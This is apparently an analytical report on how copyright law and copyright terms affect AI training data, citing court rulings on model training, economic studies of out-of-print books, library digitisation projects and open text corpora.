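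Szpunar nevertheless concluded provisionally that the mining exception covers the copies made in training, and that the international limits on copyright exceptions do not require a narrower reading. He was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) identifies two risks in the opinion, which are taking articles from behind a paywall and giving answers that follow an article closely enough to replace it. Anyone may still repeat the facts in an article.

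German courts have reached different outcomes depending on what the defendant did. Hollich reports that in *Kneschke v. LAION* they allowed a non-profit research body to copy images from the web to build a training dataset. But in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, the Munich regional court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics by storing them in its model and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

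The same court went further in July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose system generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes four infringements of six sample songs: copying them for training in the United States, holding memorised copies in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and producing similar songs. The judges applied American law to the copying in the United States and spent thirty pages on fair use. Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, so it lacked lawful access to the recordings. For the memorised copies, the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of the original.

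Britain's High Court reached the opposite conclusion about what a model contains when Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. The other part of the claim failed because the training had not taken place in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

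An Indian court has come closer than any other to generally permitting training on copyrighted works. The news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its reports, and in July 2026 the court refused. Kishor (2026), in *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*, reports that Justice Amit Bansal treated the training as fair dealing, an exception limited to purposes listed in the statute. Verma, in *Has "private use" become an AI safe harbour?*, criticises the judge for stretching a provision on private use to cover commercial training. The order is interim, and ANI has appealed on grounds similar to Verma's. By mid-September the court had asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

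### Training on a book and publishing it

Permission to train on a book rarely includes permission to give the book to anyone else. Judge Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning partly because the company did not redistribute the scans. A British researcher who analyses protected books cannot pass the copies to a colleague at another university unless the copyright owners agree. Japan's exception is broader and can cover sharing a dataset for analysis, but it probably does not cover a public download that people could also use to read the books.

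Copyright has limited how training datasets are distributed. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training, was removed from its main host in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. LAION avoided republishing pictures by distributing a list of web addresses and captions, so users must download the images themselves. Some of the links stop working each year, so researchers who use the list at different times get different collections.

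The formula for books of unknown status can show why a cautious developer might train on a book but leave it out of a public corpus. If *q* is the probability that a court would find the use of an in-copyright book unlawful, the probability that the use is unlawful is *pq*, and the use is worthwhile when (1 − *pq*)*V* > *pqL*. If *p* is 0.25, as for an unreviewed American book, and the developer puts *q* at 0.2 for training on a bought copy, the benefit *V* needs to exceed only one nineteenth of the loss *L*. For publishing the full text, *q* is close to 1, so the earlier threshold of a third of *L* still applies. Training can be worth the risk even when the book is certainly in copyright, although publishing the text almost never is.

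Users of a public domain corpus can count how many of its authors were women, remove test questions that would inflate a model's scores, correct scanning errors, and publish the improved version. Outsiders can do none of this when a company trains on a private collection, even if the training is lawful. Fair use can widen the range of works a model learns from, which some scholars expect to reduce bias, but it does not let outsiders check the result.

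Copyright terms may also affect whether models can be shared. If a model contains copies of works it has memorised, as the Munich court held, publishing the model for download also distributes those copies. A group that releases an open model would then risk liability in Germany, even if the training was lawful where it took place. Under the High Court's reasoning in the Getty case, the group would not face this risk in the UK. Training a model only on works in the public domain in both countries avoids the risk.

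### Buying and scanning printed books

The practice that Alsup approved is the strongest evidence that copyright terms hardly restrict large developers. According to PPC Land, Anthropic spent millions of dollars on printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals. The Authors Guild puts the number of books in the millions. A company that does this can train on last year's bestseller as easily as on a novel from 1930, without a licence or a rights determination. A shorter copyright term would save it little more than the price of the older books that would leave copyright.

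The order comes from one trial judge, and other American courts need not follow it. The approach also helps only with books that are for sale. Many old newspapers, pamphlets and local histories survive only in a few libraries, and a library will not give up its last copy for someone to cut up.

Each developer must also buy and scan its own copies. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, a collection of a million books would cost $20 million, a minor expense for a leading AI company but more than most university departments could spend. Ten companies that each built the same collection would spend $200 million in total, and they could not lawfully pool the scans. By contrast, the Harvard corpus described earlier gives all its users nearly a million volumes that were scanned only once.

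Companies may keep their scans private even after the copyrights expire. Expiry permits publication but does not require it, and a company that has paid for a collection has a commercial reason to keep it from competitors. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction*, objects on behalf of the Copyright Alliance to destroying the books. The loss is small for common paperbacks, but destroying scarce titles could leave libraries fewer copies to scan when the books enter the public domain.

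The developers of the most capable models can buy and scan twentieth-century books, so copyright terms do not keep those books out of the models. Graduate students, small companies and libraries that want to publish a corpus cannot buy a million books, negotiate with thousands of publishers or defend a lawsuit for several years. They therefore depend much more on works whose copyright has expired or whose owners have licensed them openly.

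### The rights holders' case

Authors and publishers object to this approach. They argue that developers copy complete works for profit and should pay for the works their products depend on, just as they pay for chips and electricity. Buying one second-hand copy gives the author nothing. They also argue that licence fees would help pay for new writing. The Anthropic settlement and the German rulings support their complaints about piracy and memorised text. Chhabria and the Copyright Office support their argument about dilution, though no plaintiff in these cases has yet proved the harm.

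Judges disagree about whether developers could afford to pay for training text. Chhabria rejected Meta's suggestion that having to pay would be against the public interest. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the Delhi High Court held that needing licences from many sources would make developing language models economically unviable. Anthropic paid $3,000 per book as compensation for piracy, and at that rate a million books would cost $3 billion. An ordinary licence might cost far less, particularly if a collecting society could license many owners' works at once, as some European politicians propose.

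If the rights holders win, the copyright term will matter much more to large developers than it does now. Each January, copyright would expire on another year's worth of American books, and developers could train on them without paying. The change would affect small developers most, because the Justice Department is probably right that large companies could more easily afford licence fees. An exception for non-commercial research would reduce the effect on universities but would not let them publish the books they had trained on.

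## How copyright affects which books and music stay on sale

A developer who buys and scans books can get only the titles that someone is selling, and most titles go off sale long before their copyright ends. *What Happens When Books Enter the Public Domain?* (Flynn, Giblin and Petitjean, 2019) cites Australian government estimates that a book typically earns money for 1.4 to 5 years and that about 90% of titles are unavailable in physical form within two years. An American copyright from 1940 lasts 95 years. For most of that time, the owner of a typical book isn't selling it, and no one else can publish it without the owner's permission.

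Suppose a publisher would have to spend $2,000 to reissue an old novel and expects to sell 100 copies, earning $5 on each before that expense. The publisher won't reissue it. A small firm that could reissue it for $300 would make $200, but it needs permission, and finding the owner and agreeing a contract could easily cost more than $200. Once the copyright expires, the small firm can reissue the novel without permission.

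Some economists expect the opposite. If a publisher pays to edit and advertise an old book that anyone may print, rivals can sell the same text without sharing the expense, so perhaps nobody will bother. This is the underuse hypothesis, and Congress relied on a version of it when it extended copyrights in 1998. Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, had told a Senate committee in 1995 that "a public domain work is an orphan", as Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, quotes him. (He meant a work that has no owner, rather than one whose owner is hard to find.)

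### New books on Amazon

The best-known evidence against the hypothesis is a random sample of the new books for sale on Amazon, described in *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared* (Heald, 2014). Heald's software generated random ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions, and checked whether Amazon sold a new copy under each. Only about 1% of the numbers matched a book, so collecting 7,000 books took several weeks, according to an earlier draft, *How Copyright Makes Books and Music Disappear* (Heald, 2013). He then searched the Library of Congress catalogue for the earliest edition of each book, which gave approximate dates for 2,266 titles.

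At the time, everything published in the United States before 1923 was in the public domain, and editions of pre-1923 books made up 72% of the sample. Books from the 1850s to the 1920s were plentiful, books from the 1930s to the 1980s were scarce, and the numbers rose again for the 1990s and 2000s. Flynn and colleagues report that the sample had 38 books from the 1880s and 25 from the 1980s, although publishers had issued about seven times as many books in the 1980s. A book from the 1880s was therefore about eleven times as likely to appear. Loss of interest in older books alone would make the numbers fall steadily with age, without a jump at 1923.

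A raw count exaggerates the jump, because a random ISBN is more likely to belong to a title with many editions. *The Hole in Our Collective Memory*, a downes.ca account of Heald's early data, gives the example of *Paradise Lost*, which had 401. Heald corrected for this by dividing by the median number of editions per public domain title, which was four. The mean was 16, because a few classics have hundreds of editions, and dividing by that would leave only a quarter as many old titles. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on the correction. Errors in the dates make the jump look smaller than it is, because Heald counted an old book as a newer one when the library's earliest copy was a later printing.

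The sample also provides less evidence about copyright itself than the paper's title suggests. Most owners of American books from 1923 to 1963 never renewed the copyright, so many of the missing mid-century books were free for anyone to reprint. Publishers apparently still didn't reprint them. Low demand may be part of the reason, but the cost and risk of determining whether a book was still under copyright may also have deterred publishers. Books from before 1923 did not need this check.

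For music, Heald looked at film soundtracks, since a director has to adapt or license a song whether or not anyone sells a digital copy of it. He identified 1,078 songs in 134 randomly chosen films and 836 in the hundred highest-grossing ones. Among songs 60 to 80 years old, the films used three times as many public domain songs as copyrighted ones. Overall, copyright had a weaker effect on music than on books.

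### Whether readers want the missing books

The loss of a book from sale matters more if people still want to read it. Heald's follow-up study, *The Demand for Out-of-Print Works and Their (Un) Availability in Alternative Markets* (2014), sampled the first book reviewed in the *New York Times Book Review* each month from 1930 to 2009. Of these 950 books, 292 were out of print, and Heald counted the used copies that dealers were offering. Second-hand shops stocked many mid-century books that publishers had dropped, which a Jotwell review takes as a sign of unmet demand. The evidence is weak, because copies on dealers' shelves are unsold and large print runs leave many copies behind, though dealers must expect to sell some of them.

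E-books had not filled the gap. Of the older popular books Heald checked, 94% of those in the public domain had an e-book edition, compared with 27% of those in copyright. But almost all popular songs from 1923 to 1932, which were also in copyright, were on iTunes. Heald suggests that two court rulings explain the difference. In one, the court interpreted an old music licence broadly enough to cover new formats. In the other, the court held that a contract to publish a work "in book form" did not include e-books, so publishers needed new agreements with authors or their heirs before they could digitise their back catalogues. If he is right, the contracts did as much as the length of copyright to keep those books off sale.

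A random sample consists mostly of forgotten books, so it can mislead about the availability of books people still want. Heald had already studied bestsellers in *Property Rights and the Efficient Exploitation of Copyrighted Works* (2008), which compared 166 popular novels from 1913 to 1922 with 168 from the following decade, nearly all of which were still in copyright. By 2006, 98% of the older group were in print, compared with 74% of the newer. But the 20 novels in each group with the most readers today were all in print. Copyright made a difference to the former bestsellers that few people now remember, but famous books stay on sale whether or not they are in copyright.

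Copyright also affected what readers paid for the famous novels. The cheapest copy of a copyrighted one cost 81% more on average than the cheapest copy of one in the public domain. The 20 famous public domain novels averaged 29.1 editions each, compared with 8.9 for the copyrighted ones. Across all the novels, the cheapest copies cost the same in both groups.

The gap in availability is also recent. According to Heald (2007), the two groups were in print at similar rates until 2001, when the public domain novels began to pull ahead. He thinks cheaper scanning and new kinds of publisher made it worthwhile to serve the few readers of the least popular titles. Publishers could legally reissue these novels once the copyright expired, but they didn't do so until reissuing became cheaper.

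### Prices, editions and actual sales

Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, used a stronger design. She looked for a break at 1923 in the availability and price of 249 bestselling novels from 1910 to 1936. An author writing in 1922 could not have known that Congress would make 1923 the copyright cutoff in 1998, so books from just before and just after it should differ only in copyright. The American Economic Association summarises her main result as 26 fewer editions in 2013 for the titles still in copyright. She also estimated that copyright raised prices by 27%, and that readers lost more from the 1998 extension than copyright owners gained.

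Liebowitz (2023), in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright’s Consequences?*, disputes nearly all of this. He obtained sales records from BookScan, which collects data from retailers, for novels that had been on the annual top-ten bestseller lists between 1895 and 1950. Many of the editions that other researchers had counted were listings with no sales. Of 774 listed editions of these novels, 480 sold nothing in 2004, and 311 sold nothing in thirteen years. Print-on-demand companies can advertise an old book at almost no cost and print a copy only if someone orders it. One such firm, BiblioBazaar, produced 272,930 titles in 2009.

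| Measure, for former bestsellers | Public domain | In copyright |
|---|---|---|
| In print, 2006 (Heald) | 98% | 74% |
| Editions per title (Reimers) | 43.7 | 7.4 |
| Listed as in print, 2004 (Liebowitz) | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Sold at least one new copy, 2004 (Liebowitz) | 41.1% | 47.5% |
| Average copies sold, among titles that sold any, 2004 (Liebowitz) | 2,320 | 8,799 |
| Median copies sold, among titles that sold any, 2004 (Liebowitz) | 7.5 | 178 |

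The advantage of the public domain disappears when measured by sales. The difference between 41.1% and 47.5% is not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that copyright had no clear effect on whether an old bestseller found any buyers. The journal version, *Have We Misunderstood Copyright?*, goes further and concludes that copyright increases the number of old titles sold.

Liebowitz thinks publishers promote the books they own, although he did not measure what they spent on promotion. He argues against the rival explanation that free downloads replaced sales of public domain books. He notes that copyrighted titles already sold 3.8 times as many copies in 2004, when few people read e-books, and that the ratio was lower in 2012 and 2016, when many did.

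Age is harder to rule out as an explanation, because his copyrighted novels date from 1923 to 1950 and his public domain ones from 1895 to 1922. When he compares only novels published near the cutoff, the typical copyrighted title still sells more. But public domain titles have higher average sales in windows of up to six years on either side of the cutoff. The copyrighted average overtakes theirs only when the window widens to 1916–1929, which adds one very big seller. Because a few titles account for most of the sales, the fourfold difference in averages is not a reliable estimate of copyright's effect.

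The two economists agree more closely on price. Liebowitz finds that copyrighted editions cost about 20% more on average, and about 50% more among the best-selling quarter of editions (his coefficient of 0.508 on the logarithm of price implies 66%). That quarter accounts for 98.9% of copies sold, so most buyers of a copyrighted classic pay the larger premium. A later comment on Reimers's article, also called *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, excludes used books from her data and finds a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect.

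Liebowitz also put the BookScan figures into Reimers's economic model. She had estimated that a public domain title was worth about $12,500 a year to readers and publishers together, and a copyrighted one about $8,000. With his sales figures, the copyrighted title is worth more, at $28,664 compared with $18,461. However, $22,377 of the larger figure is publishers' profit. Even on the corrected data, readers benefit nearly three times as much from a public domain title ($18,461) as from a copyrighted one ($6,287).

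Someone assembling a training corpus needs only one accurate copy of a text, so whether an edition exists matters much more than how many copies it sells. The listings that Liebowitz rightly discounts as a measure of reading may therefore still be useful for training, although many are reprints of scans that libraries already hold.

### Whether works need an owner

Valenti claimed that a work without an owner would survive only in poor versions, if at all. Audiobooks are a good test because a professional recording costs far more to make than a reprint. For *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter the Public Domain?* (2013), Buccafusco and Heald searched online shops for recordings of bestsellers from before and after 1923. According to Flynn and colleagues' summary, 33% of 171 public domain books had at least one recording, compared with 16% of 174 copyrighted books. Among the most popular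 titles, the shares were 100% and 80%. Listeners in Buccafusco and Heald's study judged professional readings of public domain and copyrighted books to be of similar quality. A bad reading lowered listeners' opinion of the book, but the book's legal status made no difference.

Old sound recordings allow an even more direct comparison, because owners and non-owners dealt with the same works. In a random sample of 1,500 American recordings from 1890 to 1964, Brooks (2005) found that the rights holders had reissued 14% on CD. Foreign labels and small American firms "operating under the legal radar" had reissued another 22% without holding the rights, even though they had no exclusivity and some risked being sued.

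The best evidence for Valenti's side is from the nineteenth century, when American law did not protect foreign books. Khan (2004) found that publishers were reluctant to print these books because a rival could copy the edition and sell it for less. They informally agreed not to reprint one another's titles, a private substitute for copyright. Heald attributes their caution to the high cost of typesetting and printing. That can't be the whole explanation, since modern firms pay for competing audiobooks, but the fear of being undercut makes most sense when the first copy is expensive, and it is less of a concern with scans and e-books.

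### The same books under different terms

Comparisons across the 1923 line measure the effect of copyright on books about 70 to 100 years old. They don't measure how many more titles would be on sale if terms were, say, twenty years shorter. A book that leaves copyright at 50 may have more readers than one that leaves at 95, and its copyright owner is more likely to be selling it already.

Flynn and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the copyright term itself. They selected authors who died between 1962 and 1967 and are treated as significant in the Oxford Companions to literature. In April 2018, they looked up which of these authors' e-books commercial publishers were offering to public libraries. The authors' books were out of copyright in New Zealand and Canada, where copyright then lasted for the author's life plus 50 years, and in copyright in Australia, where it lasts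 for life plus 70. In the United States, their copyright status depended on publication dates and renewals. Libraries could license 599 titles in Canada, 582 in New Zealand, 551 in Australia and 521 in the United States.

Australia and New Zealand give the clearest comparison, because publishers usually offer the two countries almost identical lists. New Zealand had only 0.7% more titles than Australia in a control group of 94,328, but 5.6% more in the main sample. Some of that gap came from packaging, such as two novels sold together in one country and separately in the other. After the researchers allowed for this, twelve titles were available in New Zealand but not in Australia, including three by William Faulkner and two by C. S. Lewis. No titles were available only in Australia. Twenty extra years of copyright therefore reduced the number of titles on offer to Australian libraries by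 about 2%.

Price differences followed the same pattern. Of the titles on sale in both countries, 64 were cheaper in New Zealand, 12 were more expensive there and 474 cost the same. Some publishers apparently didn't adjust their prices when copyright expired. Random House, for example, charged US$15.76 for a licence to lend *Brave New World* in both countries, although New Zealand libraries could get another edition for 99 cents.

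The North American gap was much wider, with 101 titles available in Canada but not in the United States, compared with 38 available in the United States but not in Canada. Assuming 13 loans per licence, libraries paid an average of $0.96 per loan in Canada and $2.02 per loan for copyrighted titles in the United States. The researchers suspect that American publishers avoid reissuing some books that are out of copyright because they are unsure whether the copyrights were renewed and could owe damages for a mistake. If so, part of the gap comes from the way American law used to calculate the copyright term, and that part would remain even if Congress shortened the term.

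An older British reform shows how the length of copyright affects book prices. Until 1814, copyright lasted 14 years, with another 14 if the author was still alive. Parliament then gave every book at least 28 years, which doubled the term for books whose authors had died before the first 14 years ended and changed little for the rest. *Dead Poets' Property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) compared the two groups and found that the longer term raised prices. Liebowitz reports the paper's estimate as about 43%, while Flynn and colleagues report it as about 100%. Publishers of the period started with an expensive edition and released cheaper ones as the copyright neared its end, so a longer term kept prices high for longer. Their main customers were commercial lending libraries, so the percentage may not apply to modern bookshops.

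Cheaper copies can also change what people write next. During the Second World War, the US government licensed American publishers to reprint German-owned science books without the owners' consent. Biasi and Moser, in *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2021), found that scientists then cited the reprinted books more, largely because researchers at less wealthy institutions could get them. The copyright term of these books did not change, so the study is evidence about the effect of lower prices. A shorter term would lower prices only for books old enough for their copyright to have expired, and a science book may be out of date by then.

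These findings suggest that a shorter copyright term would make some old books cheaper and bring a few back on sale, but low demand limits the effect. Flynn and colleagues studied 227 authors and found that 135 of them, including five Pulitzer Prize winners, had no e-book on offer in any of the four countries. Their books were already free to reissue in two of those countries, but no commercial publisher had thought it worth supplying them to libraries.

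## How copyright affects digitisation and online reuse

A corpus builder can get a book's text without the publisher's help if a library owns a copy and someone scans it. Copyright can still keep the book out of a corpus at four stages. The library may refuse to let it be scanned, the website that holds the scan may not show the text, users may be unable to download it in bulk, or they may have no right to republish it.

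### From the shelf to the scanner

In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several large libraries and make them searchable, a project now called Google Books. Nagaraj and Reimers (2023), in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, put the cost at about $16 a book, based on an estimate of $400 million for 25 million books. By 2019 Google had scanned more than 40 million books.

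Each library chose which books to let Google scan. Michigan and Stanford included books in copyright. Harvard feared lawsuits and bad publicity, so it offered only books whose copyright had expired. For American books, that meant those published before 1923. Between 2005 and 2009 Google worked through Harvard's Widener Library shelf by shelf, scanning more than 250,000 books and leaving a similar number published from 1923 to 1943. Many of the American books it left were probably in the public domain too, because few owners had renewed their copyrights.

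Google gave each library a copy of its scans, and in 2008 a group of universities founded HathiTrust to store them together. As of mid-2017, about 95% of HathiTrust's books came from Google's project. The Internet Archive, a non-profit in San Francisco, also scans books.

### Search, snippets and lending

Google shows the full text of books it considers in the public domain. For a book in copyright, it usually shows only "snippets", a few lines around the words the user searched for. The Authors Guild and five publishers sued in 2005 because Google had copied whole books without permission. The parties proposed a settlement that would have let Google sell access to millions of out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected, but a judge rejected it in 2011. The publishers then settled, while the Authors Guild continued its case.

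The authors lost twice in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In 2014 the court ruled for HathiTrust, whose search tool lists the pages on which a word appears without showing any of the text. The court also let HathiTrust give full texts to people whose disabilities prevent them from reading print. In 2015 it approved Google's snippets, which each cover about an eighth of a page. Google blocks one page in ten completely, and the authors' researchers could recover only 16% of a book's text after weeks of searching. The judges thought search helped people learn about books without giving them a substitute for the books.

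The Internet Archive went further and lent out whole books. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* explains that under controlled digital lending, a library scans a book it has lawfully acquired and lends the file with technical protection against copying. The library never has more copies in circulation, printed and digital together, than it owns in print. Four publishers sued the Archive in 2020 over 127 books, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*. In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit found that all four fair use factors favoured the publishers. The Copyright Alliance's *Hachette Book Group, et al., v. Internet Archive* notes that the judges did not consider turning a printed book into a digital one transformative. The Archive did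 not take the case to the Supreme Court.

Under these rulings, a library can scan an in-copyright book and let the public search it, but generally can't let the public read it online. HathiTrust's research centre can publish how often each word appears on each page of such books, and has released these counts for about 17 million volumes. Historians can use the counts to trace when a word became common, but they are no use for pretraining because they don't preserve word order. Researchers can also run programs on the full texts inside the centre's secure system, as long as they take out only the results.

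### The gap in twentieth-century collections

HathiTrust has counted 7.0 million public domain volumes among 17.6 million, or about 40%. In April 2015 it had about 5 million open works out of 13.3 million, or 38%, including nearly 20,000 that rights holders had chosen to open. The share has barely moved because the copyrights that expire each year cover only a small part of the collection. Miller, who charted HathiTrust's works from 1928, found 63,000 that were due to open in January 2024, less than half a percent of the total.

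How many of the books libraries have scanned can be read online depends on when they were published. American readers can now open nearly all of HathiTrust's books published through 1930. For American books published from 1931 to 1963, access depends on the copyright reviews described earlier. Copyright renewal was automatic for books published from 1964 on, so HathiTrust can open little from those years beyond government publications, works that lacked a copyright notice and books whose copyright owners agree.

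Europe's collections show a similar gap, which librarians call the twentieth-century black hole. Europeana, the EU-funded website that brings together digitised items from libraries, museums and archives, had 45 million objects in 2015, of which 7.3 million had reliable dates. Europeana's *The missing decades* (2015) reports that 35% of the dated objects came from the first half of the twentieth century and only about 11% from the second half, although far more was published after 1950. More than ten years later, the second half still makes up only 10.43% of the collection, according to Wolters Kluwer.

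Europeana says it cannot prove that copyright caused the gap, but many of its partners told it they avoid twentieth-century material because the rights are complicated. Clearing rights is among the most expensive parts of a digitisation project. Copyright probably explains much of the gap but not all of it, because the gap starts later than the law alone would explain. In 2015 a European book was in copyright if its author had died after 1944. That must have included many books from the 1920s and 1930s, yet the numbers fell sharply only from the 1950s. Institutions may take more risks with older works, or they may digitise their oldest and most fragile items first.

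According to Melissa Terras, a professor of digital cultural heritage, computer tools for studying culture cannot cover the period between 1910 and the rise of social media (Mackinlay, 2021, *Why is most of the 20th Century invisible to AI?*). This still fairly describes research that depends on open collections, but it is less true of companies that buy and scan modern books.

The EU's scheme for works no longer on sale has so far done little to fill the gap. COMMUNIA's *Barriers to licensing OOCWs under Article 8* (2026) reports that licence fees can strain the budgets of libraries and museums, even though the works have little or no commercial value. In the three countries that use the scheme most, licences cost about €1.2 million a year in public money. Luxembourg's national library put its first 4,000 such works online in February 2026.

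### A magazine that is half in copyright

Older books differ from newer ones in many ways besides copyright, so comparing their use online can mislead. Nagaraj (2017), in *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, found a case in which almost everything else was the same. In December 2008 Google Books put every back issue of *Baseball Digest* online with the publisher's consent. Issues from before 1964 were in the public domain because the publisher had never renewed their copyright, while later issues were still in copyright. Anyone could read both on the same website, but only the older issues were free to copy.

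Nagaraj counted how often Wikipedia cited the issues from each year between 1944 and 1984, using versions of its pages saved every December from 2004 to 2012. He estimated

citationsᵢₜ = α + β(freeᵢ × afterₜ) + γᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

where *i* is the year of the magazine and *t* the year of the Wikipedia page. The variable "free" is 1 for issues from before 1964, and "after" is 1 from 2009 onwards. The term γᵢ allows some years of the magazine to be more interesting than others, and δₜ allows for Wikipedia's growth. The coefficient β then measures how many more citations the public domain issues gained after digitisation than the copyrighted ones did.

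The answer was 5.6 citations for each year of the magazine. Nagaraj describes this as a 135% difference, but he divides by an average of 4.2 citations that includes the five years before digitisation, when Wikipedia hardly cited the magazine at all. His more cautious estimate, which uses logarithms, is about 32%. The raw counts for 2012 are easier to interpret:

| Average citations per year of the magazine, 2012 | Public domain issues | Copyrighted issues |
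|---|---|---|
| All citations | 20.95 | 10.33 |
| Citations for text | 10.95 | 10.24 |
| Citations for images | 10.00 | 0.10 |

Copyright is very likely the cause. Wikipedia cited the two groups equally rarely before digitisation, and the gain in citations afterwards drops sharply at the legal boundary, from about 51 for the 1963 issues to about 17 for the 1964 issues.

Nearly all of the difference came from images. Wikipedia's editors could read an article from 1970 and restate its facts, but they could use a photograph only by copying it. Corpus builders copy text rather than restate it, so the figures for images are probably the better guide to how copyright affects a public corpus.

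The gain was slow to appear because editors first had to discover that the older issues were free to use. Most of it came around 2011. One experienced editor told Nagaraj about seeing a free picture of the player Brooks Robinson from the magazine and realising that there must be others.

Nagaraj also followed the Wikipedia pages of 541 players who had been nominated for baseball's Hall of Fame. By 2012, pages for players who started before 1964 had an average of 1.8 images, compared with 0.9 for later players. They also gained about 20 more monthly views than later players' pages, against an average of 101. The estimate for views is less reliable because there is little data from before digitisation. The gains were largest for the less celebrated players, presumably because editors already had other material on the stars. These results all concern one magazine about a sport with devoted editors,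 so the percentages may not apply to other subjects.

### Photographs of authors

Heald, Erickson and Kretschmer (2015), in *The Valuation of Unprotected Works*, found the same pattern in the Wikipedia pages of 362 authors who had written bestsellers between 1895 and 1969. Of the pages for the earliest-born group, 93% had a picture, compared with about half of those for authors born after 1910. The later-born authors should have been easier to illustrate, because photography became cheaper and more common over the authors' lifetimes. Across all the pages, 79% of the pictures were freely usable.

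Heald and colleagues then estimated what free pictures are worth. Picture agencies charged about $120 a year to license a portrait of an author for a website. For 25 of the authors, the agencies were selling effectively the same public domain picture that Wikipedia used for free. The researchers also compared matched pages with and without pictures and found that a picture raised views by 6% to 22%. Extrapolating to the whole of Wikipedia, they put the total value at $246 million to $270 million a year.

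The total is much weaker evidence than the comparison of birth dates. It rests on the agencies' asking prices, which the foundation that runs Wikipedia could not have paid from its annual budget of $45.9 million. Heald and colleagues also count openly licensed pictures as public domain. About three quarters of the images in Wikimedia's library were under open licences, so much of the value probably comes from living photographers who chose to share their work.

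### Free scans and sales of printed books

Authors and publishers feared that people would stop buying books they could read free on Google. Nagaraj and Reimers tested this for old books, using Harvard's scanning partnership with Google and sales records for 9,204 titles. Google scanned different shelves at different times, for reasons unrelated to the books' popularity, so the researchers could compare each book's sales before and after it went online with sales of books not yet scanned or never scanned.

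Putting the full text online raised sales of printed copies by an estimated 4.8% and the chance that a title sold at all in a given year by 7.7 percentage points. Sales rose by over 30% for books that had sold between 1 and 500 copies in 2003 and 2004, but showed no clear change for more popular ones. Readers were apparently finding little-known books through Google and buying them. Within Harvard, where librarians and a good catalogue already helped people find books, digitisation reduced loans by about 5%.

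Publishers used the scans too. Each digitised title gained about two more new editions a year, nearly all from small publishers, and these editions account for roughly half of the increase in sales. Liebowitz's warning about listings that never sell a copy also applies to them, but the growth in recorded sales shows that people bought at least some.

Nagaraj and Reimers calculate that digitising a book earned publishers about $3,750, against a scanning cost of $16. The revenue figure is almost certainly too high, because they apply a 5% increase to average sales of about 5,000 copies over nine years, but the median title sold none. A few popular books account for most of that average, and those books gained nothing from digitisation. The study also can't show what would happen if Google gave away the full text of recent books, because every book Google scanned at Harvard was out of copyright.

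### Barriers that remain after copyright expires

Books that were passed over for scanning while in copyright are not automatically scanned when the copyright expires. The Harvard books from 1923 that Google passed over have been in the public domain since 2019, but unless another library's copy has been scanned, someone must pay to digitise them. At Google's price of $16 a book, scanning as many works as HathiTrust holds from 1928 would cost about $1 million. A small library would pay more per book, because Google's price depended on scanning millions of books.

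Contracts can restrict the use of existing scans. Google's agreements with its partner libraries limit automated downloading and the passing on of copies. As a result, anyone can read Google's scans of public domain books on HathiTrust's website, but only members of partner institutions can download a whole book at once, and researchers who want thousands of books have to apply and accept conditions. Google also asks people, in a notice at the front of its own public domain files, to use them only for non-commercial purposes. These conditions matter more for training than for reading because building a corpus requires copying many books.

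Even Harvard had trouble retrieving the scans of its own collection from Google. Cargnelutti and colleagues had to write software to fetch them. Most of the files were not ready to download, so the team had to request conversion and wait in a queue. The whole process took at least 15 days.

When Harvard released the text of its public domain volumes in 2025, it required users to accept a non-commercial licence and further terms and to give their contact details. It held back the page images but offered to share them with researchers and libraries. Cargnelutti and colleagues say they wanted to find out who was using the collection and build a community around it. But the terms prevent a company from using the files for a commercial model, even though copyright no longer protects the books. Strictly speaking, these restrictions put Harvard's copy outside the data commons, although an unrestricted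 scan of the same book would belong to it.

The release has still been useful. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports that the volumes supplied much of the training data for Talkie, a language model released in April 2026 and trained only on text published before 1931. Harvard was then planning a larger release of books, along with about two million newspaper pages digitised with the Boston Public Library.

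Some institutions claim copyright in the scans themselves, often because they earn a little money from licensing them. In the United States, an exact copy of a page gets no new copyright, and converting the page to text does not revive the copyright in its words in any country. A separate EU right can protect a database for 15 years if its maker invested substantially in it, which may affect someone who copies a large part of a digital library. Europeana (2025) urges institutions to keep works in the public domain after digitising them, and notes that authors' moral rights, such as the right to be named, can outlast copyright in some countries.

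Terms of use are easier to avoid than copyright, because a contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. If a second library scans the same 1925 novel and publishes the text without conditions, everyone can copy that version, whatever terms Google or Harvard sets for its own users. While the novel was in copyright, another scan would not have made it free to republish.

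## How much freely usable text exists, and of what kind

Several groups have gathered freely usable text into corpora that anyone can download and train on. The two largest each hold about two trillion tokens. Text whose copyright has expired makes up 44% of one and 3% of the other, so how much copyright duration matters to such a corpus depends a good deal on what its builders set out to collect.

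### The main collections

The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025, contains nearly eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. Source code makes up 63% of it. The team removed poor code, duplicates and garbled scans, which left 1.8 terabytes. Their training runs averaged about four bytes per token, so the cleaned version holds roughly 460 billion tokens.

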